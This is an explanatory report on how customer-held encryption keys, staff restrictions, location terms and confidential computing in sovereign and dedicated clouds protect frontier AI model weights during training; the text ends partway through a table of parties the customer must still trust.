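# Customer-held keys, staff restrictions and location terms in sovereign and dedicated clouds, and what they are worth for frontier AI training

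## What sovereign and dedicated clouds promise, and what a training cluster has to protect

A cloud provider runs computers and rents them out over a network. A *sovereign cloud* is a cloud product whose provider promises control of data and operations within one jurisdiction, with machines located in a named territory and run by people from that territory. The customer may also hold the encryption keys. A *dedicated cloud* is cloud hardware, anything from one server to a whole campus, that the provider reserves for one customer. These labels are used loosely. In November 2026, two analysts introducing a buyers' guide in SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign or not?* (2026) remarked that most people still could not agree on what sovereignty means.

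The companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable ones, are also very large cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The rented machines hold the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. A competitor who copied the weights could run the model or train it further at negligible cost, as Jain, Go and Mahajan point out in *CloakLM* (2026).

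So a laboratory that rents a cluster keeps its main asset, the model weights, on another company's property. The protection that sovereign and dedicated terms give depends on who controls each part of the cluster and where in it someone could read the weights.

### Who owns and runs a rented cluster

A cluster consists of a building, a power supply, servers full of AI chips, a network that joins them, a control plane, and the customer's own software. The *control plane* is the set of systems the provider uses to manage the cloud, which handle identity, scheduling, updates, billing and logs. These layers often have different owners.

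At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, builds and co-owns the data centre and leases it to Oracle, according to Asplund's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* also lists Crusoe as the operator, with power from the Texas grid and on-site gas generators. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses but does not run the facility. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the total at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, with 824 megawatts of power for the computing equipment alone. Since OpenAI rents from Oracle as a cloud customer, Oracle presumably runs the control plane. Crusoe employees may therefore control physical access while Oracle employees hold the administrator passwords, and any promise to OpenAI about who enters the building depends on Oracle's lease with Crusoe.

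Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic has fewer parties. Amazon built Project Rainier's Indiana complex exclusively to train and run Anthropic's models, as OODA Loop relayed. Anthropic uses Rainier through EC2, Amazon's ordinary service for renting virtual computers, according to PPC Land.

The provider's responsibilities depend on what the customer rents. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says in the *Frequently Asked Questions* about its European Sovereign Cloud that it is responsible for everything from the host operating system and the virtualisation layer down to the physical security of the site, while the customer is responsible for the applications on top. A customer that rents bare machines is also responsible for the operating system.

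Even then, the provider usually has a way in through the hardware. Servers in large data centres normally carry a baseboard management controller, a small second computer with its own memory and network connection, so that technicians can repair machines remotely. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that a technician who logs in to the controller gets the equivalent of a screen and keyboard on the main processors, and can control the power and update firmware. GPUs, originally graphics processors, are the usual AI chips, and Hopper and Blackwell are two generations of Nvidia's. The paper lists, among the protections of these GPUs, one that blocks every path from the controller to a tenant's data on the GPU itself.

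Some laboratories have begun to take over lower layers. Anthropic signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Kentucky (Chen, 2026, *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B*) and reportedly took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* puts Anthropic's data centre leases at $530 billion by October 2026. A tenant of a whole site can at least bargain over guards, cameras and technicians, while a customer in an ordinary cloud region takes what the provider has arranged for everybody. Owning the generators does nothing to keep the weights secret, but it reduces the number of outsiders who can switch the cluster off.

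### The path of the weights

A training run starts with random weights or with weights from an earlier run. Servers load any earlier weights from storage into host memory, the ordinary memory used by a server's main processor, and then copy them to GPU memory over an internal link (PCIe). The run then repeats a three-step cycle many times. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of data. In the backward pass, the software calculates how each weight contributed to the errors. In the update, an algorithm called the optimizer changes the weights slightly.

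A large model does not fit on one chip, so the software splits it into shards. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes a common scheme in which each GPU keeps only its own shard, collects the missing pieces from the other GPUs just before it computes a layer, and discards them afterwards. This traffic runs over fast direct links such as Nvidia's NVLink within a server, and over a network that lets one machine write directly into another's memory between servers. During training, pieces of the model's weights therefore move constantly over equipment that, on a rented cluster, belongs to the provider.

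The weights also go back to storage often. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer's state, from which a run can resume after a breakdown. Breakdowns are routine in large runs. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which used 16,000 GPUs for 54 days and had a failure every 2.8 hours, or about 460 in all. To save a checkpoint, each server copies its share from GPU memory to host memory and from there to storage. The system described in the paper does this in the background during the forward and backward passes, when the weights do not change.

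For a model of 13 billion parameters (individual weights), they measured 25 GB of weights and 148 GB of optimizer state. The optimizer state works out to between eleven and twelve bytes per parameter, or roughly three four-byte numbers. This fits the usual practice, in which the optimizer keeps two running averages for each weight and often a more precise copy of the weight itself. A thief who found only the optimizer files might therefore well have the model. *LLMTailor* describes storing the weights in a single consolidated file, ready for use at any moment, as typical, while Maurya and colleagues tested a set-up that spread them over 172 files, but in both cases the complete model is in one storage system.

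Security engineers distinguish three states of data. *Data at rest* is in storage, *data in transit* is moving over a link, and *data in use* is in memory while a processor works on it. Encryption at rest and in transit is old and common. Data in use was the gap, as Nertney and Mandakolathur put it, because a processor needs unencrypted data. The industry is trying to close that gap with *confidential computing*, hardware that encrypts and isolates data in use so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The table traces the weights through a cluster of Nvidia GPUs.

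| Where the weights are | State | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint files in storage | At rest | To anyone who has the files and can use the key |
| Host memory | In use | Yes, unless the processor runs in a confidential mode |
| Link between host memory and GPU | In transit | Yes, unless the GPU runs in a confidential mode |
| GPU memory | In use | Stored as plain numbers; a confidential mode restricts access but does not encrypt them |
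| NVLink between GPUs in a server | In transit | Yes on Hopper; on Blackwell a confidential mode encrypts it |
| Network between servers | In transit | Depends on the network and on the customer's software |

The row on GPU memory comes from Jain and colleagues, who explain that the chip needs the weights so fast and so often that encrypting them in that memory would slow it prohibitively. They write about inference, which is running a finished model for users. They regard training as less exposed because the weights keep changing and are kept on a few tightly managed clusters. That comparison is fair, but it offers a laboratory little reassurance, because the weights at any moment are a working model, and late in a run they are usually close to the final one. On a rented cluster, the provider also does much of the managing. Training and inference sometimes share machines too. Semafor reported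 that on Rainier, which spans three states, Anthropic used most of the chips for inference and a portion of them for training in the evening.

### Five products and four kinds of term

Providers sell several levels of control. Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud* offers three: software rules on top of its public regions, clouds run by a local partner, and hardware that runs on the customer's premises with no connection to Google. Microsoft has a similar range. AWS has built a separate region with its own German companies, accounts and billing. A cluster for one AI laboratory belongs on the same list, although nobody markets it as sovereign.

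| Type | Who operates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public region with added controls | The provider, under rules on location and support staff | Google Cloud Data Boundary |
| Separate sovereign region | The provider's local companies and local staff | AWS European Sovereign Cloud, Germany |
| Partner-operated national cloud | A domestic company, on the provider's technology | PREMI3NS in France, from the Thales company S3NS |
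| Disconnected private cloud | The customer or its contractor | Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped |
| Single-customer cluster | A data centre operator and a chip owner, sometimes the same company | OpenAI's Abilene campus |

In the first four rows, each offering is more independent of the provider than the one above it. PREMI3NS is designed to run for up to 12 months without a connection to Google, and Google cannot reach or shut down the air-gapped product at all. This independence limits scale. Microsoft concedes that private clouds, its strongest form of sovereignty, do not match the full cloud in cost, scalability or speed of innovation. Those limits are acceptable to a ministry with a few racks of servers, but mostly not to a laboratory that needs hundreds of thousands of chips on one network. The laboratory has to look for its protections in the last row, where the terms are negotiated.

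Sovereign and dedicated clouds offer four kinds of terms, and AWS's answers about its European cloud include all of them. On **keys**, most AWS services support encryption with "customer managed keys that are inaccessible to AWS". On **staff**, AWS gives day-to-day control only to EU residents located in the EU, and is gradually moving to EU citizens. On **location**, the infrastructure is "entirely" within the EU, as is the metadata that customers create, such as roles and resource labels. On **exclusivity**, AWS offers Dedicated Local Zones, which are infrastructure set up "for your exclusive use" in its own building or the customer's. AWS still manages and operates that infrastructure, so exclusive use keeps out other customers but not AWS.

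### Promise, restriction and evidence

A provider can back any of these terms in three ways. It can make a *contractual promise*, which gives the customer a claim if the provider breaks it. It can impose a *technical restriction*, which makes the forbidden act impossible or hard. And it can supply *evidence* that lets the customer tell whether the promise holds. Sales material tends not to distinguish the three. When Amazon (2026) launched the European Sovereign Cloud, it advertised "strong technical controls, sovereign assurances, and legal protections". This list does not name evidence separately, although the launch announcement also refers customers to an auditor's report.

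AWS's handling of operator access, meaning any ability of the provider's staff to read or change a customer's data or running workload, shows how promises, restrictions and evidence fit together. AWS promises in its service terms that controls against such access are in place. The restriction is the Nitro System, the hardware and software under its virtual computers, which AWS designed so that its own operators cannot get into a customer's workload. For evidence, AWS points to a review of the architecture by the security firm NCC Group, which found no mechanism by which AWS staff could reach customer content. The review is useful evidence about the design, but it doesn't show which software ran on a particular server at a given time. The customer needs *attestation* for that, a signed hardware report of which device and software are running, which anyone with the right reference values can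 check remotely.

Some terms can't be enforced by technical restrictions like Nitro's. A citizenship rule for technicians, for example, depends on the provider's hiring, and the evidence that the provider follows it comes from an auditor who checks personnel files. AWS has written a framework of sovereignty controls for such audits, and customers can download the reports, which cover only the sample the auditor examined from a past period.

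Microsoft's October 2026 additions to its sovereign cloud are easier to judge if promises, restrictions and evidence are kept separate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, lists three additions that matter here. Customers can hold the master key on hardware they own, which is a restriction. A European partner will oversee remote logins by Microsoft's engineers to customers' production systems, which is an organisational check by a party that Microsoft does not employ. A ledger will record that access so that nobody can alter an entry undetected, which provides evidence of the logins that reach the ledger but not of access by other routes.

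### The customers these products are for

Amazon names government, healthcare, finance, defence, energy and telecommunications as markets for its European cloud, and its early customers include an energy company and a university hospital. Microsoft and Google also target governments and regulated industries. These customers worry mostly about law and dependence. They must show a regulator where personal data is kept and who can see it, they fear that a foreign government will order the provider to hand data over, and they want to keep working if relations between countries break down. An audit report does much to satisfy a regulator. The data consists of many records, most of them in storage most of the time, and a leak of some does not expose the rest.

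A laboratory's weights are a different kind of secret. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive, and a single successful copy is a total loss that no court can reverse. During a training run the weights are in use on thousands of chips for weeks or months, and encrypted storage protects them only while they are stored. Google Cloud now lists model weights among the data its sovereign products protect at rest, in transit and in use, but it offers those products to governments and regulated firms that fine-tune or run models, at a very different scale from a frontier training run.

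The likely thieves also differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)*, relying on a 2024 study by Nevo and colleagues, warns that security good enough to keep weights from the most capable states could take many years to build. A theft could also harm people other than the laboratory's shareholders. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* gives both misuse of the model and loss of intellectual property as reasons to protect weights, and damages paid to the laboratory would not help people harmed by a stolen model.

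The same document says that many of the developer's own people have access to a large model's weights because so many teams work on it. Cloud terms offer limited protection here, since restrictions on the provider's staff don't apply to the developer's. Location matters to a laboratory because it determines which government's courts and police can reach the building, more than because of privacy law.

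## Encryption keys held by the customer

A provider's promise of customer-held keys covers only the master key. The provider's machines make, use and store nearly all the other keys that protect the customer's data. The value of the promise therefore depends on how often the provider needs the master key and on what its machines already hold when the customer withdraws it.

### Envelope encryption

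A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. It suits small jobs, such as encrypting another key, but is far too slow to encrypt terabytes of files. Microsoft therefore recommends that customers with a lot of data keep only a master key in the HSM and use it to encrypt, or *wrap*, the data keys that encrypt the files. This is called *envelope encryption*.

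AWS's *External key stores* describes how a typical storage service does this when a customer saves a file:

1. The storage service sends the key service a request for a new data key.
2. The key service generates a 256-bit data key, and the master key wraps a copy of it.
3. The key service returns both the readable data key and the wrapped copy.
4. The storage service encrypts the file with the readable key, destroys that key, and stores the wrapped copy beside the encrypted file.

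To open the file later, the storage service sends the wrapped copy of the data key back to the HSM, which unwraps it with the master key. The storage service then uses the data key to decrypt the file, which never goes to the HSM. Whoever controls the master key can therefore decide whether anyone opens a closed file, but can't stop a server that already has the data key in memory from decrypting the file.

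### Who can use the master key, and who can withdraw it

Providers offer several arrangements for the master key, which give the customer different degrees of control. In the most basic one, the provider creates the key and manages it alone. In the next, the customer has its own key and writes the policy on who may use it, but the key stays in the provider's hardware security modules (HSMs). In its standard key store, AWS creates the key, encrypts it under keys that the service manages internally, and stores several copies.

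To import a key, the customer generates it and uploads a copy. The customer can later make the key unusable by deleting the uploaded copy or letting it expire, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. Until then, AWS's services use the key as they would one that AWS had generated. A single-tenant hardware security module (HSM) is reserved for one customer inside the provider's data centre. *External key management* goes furthest, keeping the master key in an HSM outside the provider's infrastructure.

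| Arrangement | Where the master key is | Who can use it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Provider's key service | Provider's services | Provider |
| Customer-managed key | Provider's HSMs | Provider's services, within the customer's policy | Customer, by disabling the key; provider |
| Imported key | Provider's HSMs, with the original at the customer | Provider's services, within the customer's policy | Customer, also by deleting the uploaded copy; provider |
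| Single-tenant HSM | Reserved HSM in the provider's building | Accounts and services to which the customer gives a role | Customer; provider, by stopping the HSM |
| External key management | HSM of the customer or a third party | Provider's services, through requests to that HSM | Customer, by disconnecting the HSM; provider, by stopping its key service |

In every row of the table, the provider's services can use the key, since otherwise they could not open a file when the customer wants it. The provider can also withdraw the key in each case. Greater control over the key gives a government its own veto over decryption, but it doesn't stop a foreign provider from cutting the government off, because the provider keeps a veto too.

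### The single-tenant HSM on Azure

Azure Key Vault Managed HSM, Microsoft's single-tenant product, gives each customer a cluster of HSM partitions on hardware certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. Customers of Azure Key Vault's premium tier instead share HSMs that Microsoft manages.

The customer of a Managed HSM generates a *security domain*, a package of cryptographic material that isolates its cluster from all others. Microsoft cannot decrypt the keys or recover the cluster without the security domain. The customer protects it with several RSA key pairs kept offline, and recovery requires a minimum number of them, called a *quorum*. A laboratory might give one key pair each to five officers and require any three. No single employee could then rebuild the HSM elsewhere and take the master key.

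The quorum is not involved in everyday work, though. The HSM unwraps a data key for any account with the right role, so a thief who takes over such an account does not need the officers' approval.

*Key attestation* gives the customer cryptographic proof that the HSM generated a key inside its hardware boundary and uses it only there. For the master key, this is better evidence than an auditor's report because the customer can check it directly. The proof does not cover the data keys, which leave the HSM as soon as it unwraps them.

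### Moving the master key outside

AWS launched its external key store in November 2022 for regulated customers who must keep their keys outside AWS and under their sole control (AWS, 2022). AWS's key service connects to the customer's hardware security module only through a proxy, a program that the customer supplies and runs. The service sends signed requests to the proxy, which passes them on to the module.

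When a storage service needs a data key, AWS's key service generates one and encrypts a copy with its own key material. It sends only the encrypted copy to the proxy, and the customer's HSM encrypts it a second time and returns it. AWS calls this double encryption. Neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt the copy alone, so the customer cannot decrypt its files outside AWS even with its own key. If the customer deletes the corresponding key entry at AWS, nobody can recreate that entry.

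Double encryption also keeps the unencrypted data key away from the customer's HSM. But AWS's key service has that key from the start and passes it to the storage service. According to AWS's documentation, the storage service destroys the key after use or, in some services, caches it for a while. A service that secretly kept a copy could decrypt that file without sending the customer's HSM another request, and the HSM's log would look normal.

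Google Cloud's External Key Manager works in much the same way, applying one layer of encryption with Google's internal key material and another with the customer's. Google never stores or caches the external key. Customers can let Google's key service request that keys be created, rotated or destroyed in their external system, but Google cannot change the permissions there. Customers can also hire a local partner to run the external key manager. The partner then holds the keys outside Google, so the customer has one more company to trust.

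Microsoft opened a preview of external keys for Managed HSM in July 2026 and made them generally available in October (Singal, 2026, *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow*). Applications keep using Managed HSM as before, and Managed HSM forwards requests that need the external key. Microsoft published the interface as an open specification, so customers can buy a proxy, hire a partner to run one or write their own. The service covers only operations that protect data at rest.

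### Google's reason codes

Google's Key Access Justifications feature attaches a code to each request to use a key, giving the reason Google's systems need the key. The customer sets a policy on which codes to accept, and with certain external key managers from Fortanix and Thales, the customer's own system can enforce it. The feature is available only with Assured Workloads, Google's product for regulated customers.

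Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* defines the codes in the table below, and Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* gives the consequences of rejecting the first four. The consequences of rejecting the others follow from their definitions.

| Code | When Google's systems send it | What stops if the customer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-initiated access | The customer's own account uses its data | The whole service |
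| Google-initiated system operation | Automated indexing, caching, backup and similar work | The whole service |
| Customer-initiated support | Work on the customer's support ticket | Help with the rare tickets that need sensitive data |
| Google-initiated service | Debugging, or repair of failed storage | Some repairs and recovery from outages, so reliability falls |
| Response to production alert | A suspected outage | Checks and recovery that need the customer's data |
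| Google-initiated review | Security, fraud, abuse or compliance checks | Google's inspection of the encrypted data |
| Third-party data request | A legal request or legal process | Decryption under this code to answer the request |
| Reason unspecified | An error or bug left no reason available | Any operation that meets such an error |
| Reason not expected | A service involved lacks full support for the feature | Work that passes through that service |
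| Customer-authorised workflow servicing | An internal fault prevented a more exact code, or a service lacks support | Ordinary work that happens to get this code |

Two of these codes have "modified" versions, which indicate that within the past seven days a Google administrator reset the customer's top-level account, or an emergency operation by Google touched a resource in the same project or folder. The warning lapses after a week, but it is useful because somebody who takes over the customer's account would otherwise look like the customer.

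The last code in the table is a bigger gap. It can cover the customer's own access, automated work, and support access that Google initiates to protect reliability. Google recommends that customers accept this code to avoid outages. A customer who does so while rejecting Google-initiated service still permits some of the access it meant to stop.

The codes also come from Google, and the external key manager can't check whether they are true. The customer therefore relies on Google Cloud's promise, made when it announced the feature, of an "integrity commitment" that the controls work as described. The feature places a technical restriction on an honest provider's staff, but a dishonest provider, or an intruder with enough control of Google's systems, could mislabel a request as customer-initiated access, which the customer cannot reject without shutting down its own service.

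According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, the feature applies only when stored data becomes data in use. It does not cover drives inside the server (local SSDs), automatic restarts or machine images. The exclusion of local drives matters for training because training systems often write checkpoints there first and then copy them to shared storage.

A customer who wants to block access, rather than just read about it later, needs a policy that applies before the key is used. Google's audit log records the reason for an operation only after the operation has finished. An external key manager receives the request before the operation starts, so the customer's system can reject it and keep an independent record.

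### A trillion-parameter checkpoint

An illustrative example shows how little of a model ever reaches the HSM. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and its checkpoint takes 14 bytes for each of them, two for the weight and twelve for the optimizer's state. The checkpoint is then 14 terabytes:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 14 bytes = 14,000,000,000,000 bytes

Suppose also that the storage system splits the checkpoint into one-gigabyte pieces, each with its own data key. Splitting data this way is normal practice. In a demonstration that Fortanix published, a Google speaker said that Google breaks data into chunks, gives each chunk its own key, and wraps that key under a higher one. Loading the checkpoint in this example takes about 14,000 unwrap calls, one for each piece.

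Each data key is 32 bytes long, so all 14,000 come to about 450 kilobytes. Wrapping adds some overhead, but the HSM still handles very little data, and none of it is model weights. After 14,000 successful calls, the provider's machines hold all the data keys in readable form and use them to decrypt the pieces of the checkpoint. On a rented cluster, the decrypted checkpoint is then loaded into host memory and GPU memory, where the master key no longer protects it.

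The number of calls depends on how the customer stores the checkpoint. On AWS, a storage volume (a virtual disk) has one data key, so a single call could open all 14 terabytes if they fit on one volume. Using fewer keys reduces the load on the HSM but also gives the customer fewer chances to reject a request.

Providers restrict what happens to an unwrapped data key. In AWS's design, the key service encrypts a volume's data key for one particular server before sending it. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* describes how a Nitro card, a separate circuit board in that server, decrypts the key and holds it only in volatile memory while the volume is attached. An AWS technician who copied the traffic or pulled a drive would get nothing readable. This protection is valuable, but it comes from AWS's hardware, so customers would have it without an external HSM.

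The customer can also encrypt the checkpoint with its own software before writing it, as AWS notes for file systems on its volumes. The provider's storage service then never has a readable data key, but the customer's software keeps one in the memory of a machine that belongs to the provider.

### The off switch

AWS and Microsoft both advertise that customers can disconnect their HSMs. A laboratory could do so in the middle of a training run.

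Nobody, including the laboratory, can read stored checkpoints once no usable copy of their data keys is left in memory. If the laboratory has permanently destroyed the master key, the remaining ciphertext is, in AWS's phrase, "effectively crypto-shredded", meaning the files still exist but are useless to everyone. Withdrawing the key therefore works as the sales material promises for old checkpoints that nobody has opened recently.

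After a customer makes the master key unusable, some services can keep using cached data keys until the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource. A volume attached to a running machine is unaffected while it stays attached. In AWS's example, making the master key unusable "has no immediate effect" on the machine or the volume because the Nitro card already has the data key, but the next attempt to attach the volume fails.

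The training job keeps running because its weights are already in GPU memory and the computation needs no storage key. If the job saves checkpoints to an object store such as Amazon S3, where each upload requires a new data key, the next save fails. If it saves to an attached volume, saves still work. The laboratory may notice nothing until a fault forces it to replace a machine or load an older checkpoint. At the Llama 3 run's failure rate, that would probably happen within hours.

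Withdrawing the key mainly prevents files from being reopened and does not by itself stop a running job. To end all access, a laboratory must stop the job and release the machines before it withdraws the key, and it relies on the provider's control plane to release them. These steps cannot recover weights that someone has already copied in readable form.

### What external keys cost in availability

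If the customer's HSM breaks or its network connection fails, reads and writes in the cloud can fail just as they would if the customer had deliberately withdrawn the key. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* calls this an "explicit risk tradeoff" between reliability and data protection.

Google's systems wait 150 milliseconds for an answer from the external key manager. On AWS the limit is 250 milliseconds, according to HyTrust's *KeyControl Vault and AWS XKS (HYOK) Limitations*, and Securosys' *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management* gives the same figure for Azure. AWS advises a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less, in which time light in optical fibre covers about 7,000 kilometres. A laboratory that follows this advice can keep its master key in another country, but the HSM can be at most about 3,500 kilometres away by cable, and in practice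 must be a good deal closer.

Request limits matter more for large checkpoints. AWS's *Request quotas* sets a default of 1,800 requests a second for each external key store, so the 14,000 calls in the example would take about eight seconds. AWS's documentation is inconsistent on whether it will raise that limit. The customer's equipment also has to keep up, and AWS's *Monitor external key stores* recommends an external key manager that can handle the full 1,800 requests a second.

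Google's default limit is much lower, at 100 operations a second. Google Cloud's *Quotas* lists a limit of 10,000 tokens a second for external keys, and each operation uses 100 tokens. Google enforces this limit strictly, though customers can obtain a higher one. At the default, the 14,000 calls would take at least 140 seconds. Repeated after each of the roughly 460 failures in the 54-day Llama 3 run, that delay would total about 18 hours, a little over 1% of the run. The real loss could be smaller if loading overlapped with other work, or larger if several groups of servers each loaded their own copy. Saving a checkpoint in new pieces needs as many calls as loading one.

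A laboratory can tolerate such delays, but a long outage of the HSM would be much worse, because the customer would be paying for thousands of chips that sit idle until they can load a checkpoint. Google recommends at least two replicas of the external key service, each with at least three machines. For keys that serve several regions, it recommends two locations with two replicas each, or twelve machines in total. The customer also needs to back up the key, since neither Google nor AWS can recover the data if the key is lost. Microsoft's availability guarantee ends where Managed HSM calls the customer's proxy.

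### Whether external keys make data safer

When Microsoft opened the preview of external key management, it wrote that the feature is "about meeting specific regulatory constraints, not increasing baseline security". Microsoft considers ordinary Managed HSM stronger and more reliable where no rule requires an outside HSM. AWS likewise warns that for most workloads the extra burden and risk of external keys outweigh the perceived security benefits.

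Both companies have an interest in keeping customers on their own key services, but the technical argument behind their advice is sound. An external HSM returns unwrapped data keys to the same cloud machines that would receive them from the provider's key service. The customer also has to secure and maintain the HSM, which a cloud provider probably has more practice doing.

HSM makers reply that a key should be kept separate from the data it protects. Writing for Entrust, which supports Azure's external keys, Baxter (2026) calls this separation a long-standing best practice in *Taking Control of Cloud Encryption*. He also says it improves resilience, which is hard to reconcile with the cloud providers' warnings about outages. Google Cloud has made a better security argument, which is that external keys reduce how much customers have to trust the provider.

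That argument counts against Microsoft's comparison. Microsoft designed Managed HSM to handle requests inside Intel's protected hardware areas so that Microsoft's operators cannot read keys. But the HSM is in Microsoft's building, and Microsoft writes and updates the code that checks each request against the customer's rules. An external HSM, which Microsoft's staff neither run nor update, makes the final decision on each request and logs it. An intruder who had taken over the provider's storage and key systems could not quietly decrypt a year's worth of old checkpoints, because every wrapped key would have to go to the customer's HSM. The customer could notice the requests and cut them off.

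This works better when a thief's requests stand out from normal ones. During training, a cluster sends bursts of thousands of unwrap calls when it restarts after a breakdown, so a thief's burst could be mistaken for another restart. In an archive, nobody would normally be opening the final weights of a retired model or last year's checkpoints, so even a single unexpected request is a reason to investigate. Delay and downtime also matter little for an archive. AWS lets customers choose for each resource whether to use an external key, so a laboratory can put its archive behind its own HSM and use the provider's faster key service for the running job.

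An external key would protect a running job better if the HSM released data keys to a machine only after attestation showed that the machine's operator could not read its memory. Limited forms of this exist. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* describes rules that restrict certain keys to named confidential virtual machines.

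## Keeping the provider out while the chips are computing

Customer-held keys do not protect weights once a server has loaded them into memory, and an administrator who can read that memory can copy the model. AWS builds servers that its own staff cannot log in to. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that isolate a customer's workload from whoever runs the machine, which is known as confidential computing. AWS uses the same term for its own approach, but its customers have to trust AWS to isolate their workloads, while customers who rely on the chip makers' version mostly have to trust the chip makers.

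### A server without a login

A program called the hypervisor divides an ordinary cloud server among several virtual machines. An engineer who can log in to the hypervisor can usually read the memory of every virtual machine on the server.

AWS's Nitro System gives staff no way to log in to a server. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes its three parts: Nitro cards that handle storage and networking away from the main processor, a stripped-down hypervisor with no command line or remote access, and a security chip that blocks unauthorised changes to the firmware. Staff who maintain a server can send it only a limited set of administrative commands, which AWS authenticates and logs. AWS says none of these commands can return customer data.

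Because of this restriction, AWS engineers can't investigate some rare faults on the production machine and have to reproduce them, at the customer's request, on special debugging hardware. This is modest evidence that the restriction is real, because a company with hidden access would have less need for such hardware. A laboratory that agreed to such a session should use dummy weights, since the debugging machines presumably let engineers see the data on them.

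AWS also promises this restriction by contract. It states in its service terms that "AWS personnel do not have access to Your Content" on Nitro servers, that its staff have no technical means to read, copy or change that content, and that it always logs use of the administrative commands. The term applies to all AWS customers, according to the announcement in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, so a laboratory gets it without negotiating.

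The wording is unusually strong for a standard contract, but it covers only the virtual computer and the encrypted storage volumes attached to it, not checkpoints in an object store such as Amazon S3. The promise concerns AWS personnel and does not mention intruders. AWS promises to keep logs but does not, in this term, promise to show them to the customer. Elsewhere in the same document, AWS reserves the right to apply upgrades and patches, so the software that keeps staff out can change during a contract. AWS commits to reasonable efforts to give notice of scheduled upgrades and patches.

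### What the NCC Group review examined

AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review the Nitro design. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, calls this an architecture review focused on specific claims AWS had made about the security of Nitro's administrative commands. One claim was that no employee of the cloud provider can deploy code directly onto a host. AWS reported that NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claims.

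An architecture review can find a design flaw, such as a command that returns a customer's memory or a job role with too much power. It cannot show that programmers implemented the design without mistakes, or which software a given server runs. Redford and Kuan carried out their review in the first quarter of 2023, and AWS has added to the system since. AWS later commissioned NCC Group to review its managed service for running containers (packaged programs), and describes that work as an architecture review too.

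Two later additions fill some of the gap. In 2025 AWS introduced attestation for its virtual machines, which lets a customer check that a machine started from the approved software image. In 2026 it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines from one another. Wilson says that 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof show that the engine has no memory errors and lets no unauthorised information pass between virtual machines. This is much stronger evidence than a design review because it concerns the code. However, the proof does not cover every part of the server, and a customer still needs a way to know that the proven code is the code in use.

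Because AWS designs the Nitro cards, writes their firmware and runs the update system, Nitro protects much better against an individual employee, even a senior one, than against AWS acting as a company. That is a large improvement for a laboratory worried about a bribed technician or a stolen administrator password, but a laboratory worried about AWS itself needs an attestation signed by someone other than AWS.

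### Confidential computing step by step

Confidential computing moves the isolation into the processors. The protected area is called a *trusted execution environment*, and on current servers it usually contains a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia extended this protection from the main processor to the GPU with its Hopper generation, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains.

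Attestation is the part that lets a customer check the arrangement from outside. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the reason for wanting it: organisations quite often claim to run one program while others suspect them of running a different one. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how attestation works for Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Applied to a server that is about to load a checkpoint, the process runs roughly as follows:

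1. The main processor starts the customer's virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. As each layer of software loads, the system records a *measurement*, a short digital fingerprint of the code.
2. Each GPU starts in confidential mode and creates a signing key for its reports. It certifies that key with an identity key that Nvidia built into the chip.
3. The virtual machine requests a signed report on its own measurements from the processor. A certificate from Intel shows that the signature came from a genuine Intel chip.
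4. A program called the *verifier* sends each GPU a fresh random number, which the GPU includes in its signed report so that nobody can reuse an old one. The verifier checks the signature, asks Nvidia's online service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.
5. The virtual machine and each GPU agree on a secret key and encrypt everything they send over the PCIe link between them.
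6. The customer's key service checks the reports and, if they satisfy its policy, releases the key to the checkpoint. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs over the encrypted link.
7. During training on Blackwell chips, the GPUs also encrypt the traffic that they exchange over NVLink.

Attestation is useful to a laboratory because the release of the key in step 6 depends on it. A server that starts with the wrong firmware never gets the key and can't open the checkpoint. If the key didn't depend on attestation, the process would only produce a report that might go unread. The laboratory can run the key service itself, in its own building, and decide which firmware and operating system versions to accept.

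Weights in GPU memory are not encrypted, so their protection there depends on the chip's packaging and access rules. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats that memory as trustworthy because it sits in the same package as the processor, where it would be hard for outsiders to tamper with it.

### Whom the customer still has to trust

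Confidential computing takes the provider's administrators off the list of people who can read the weights. Several other parties stay on it.

| Party | What the customer relies on it for | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
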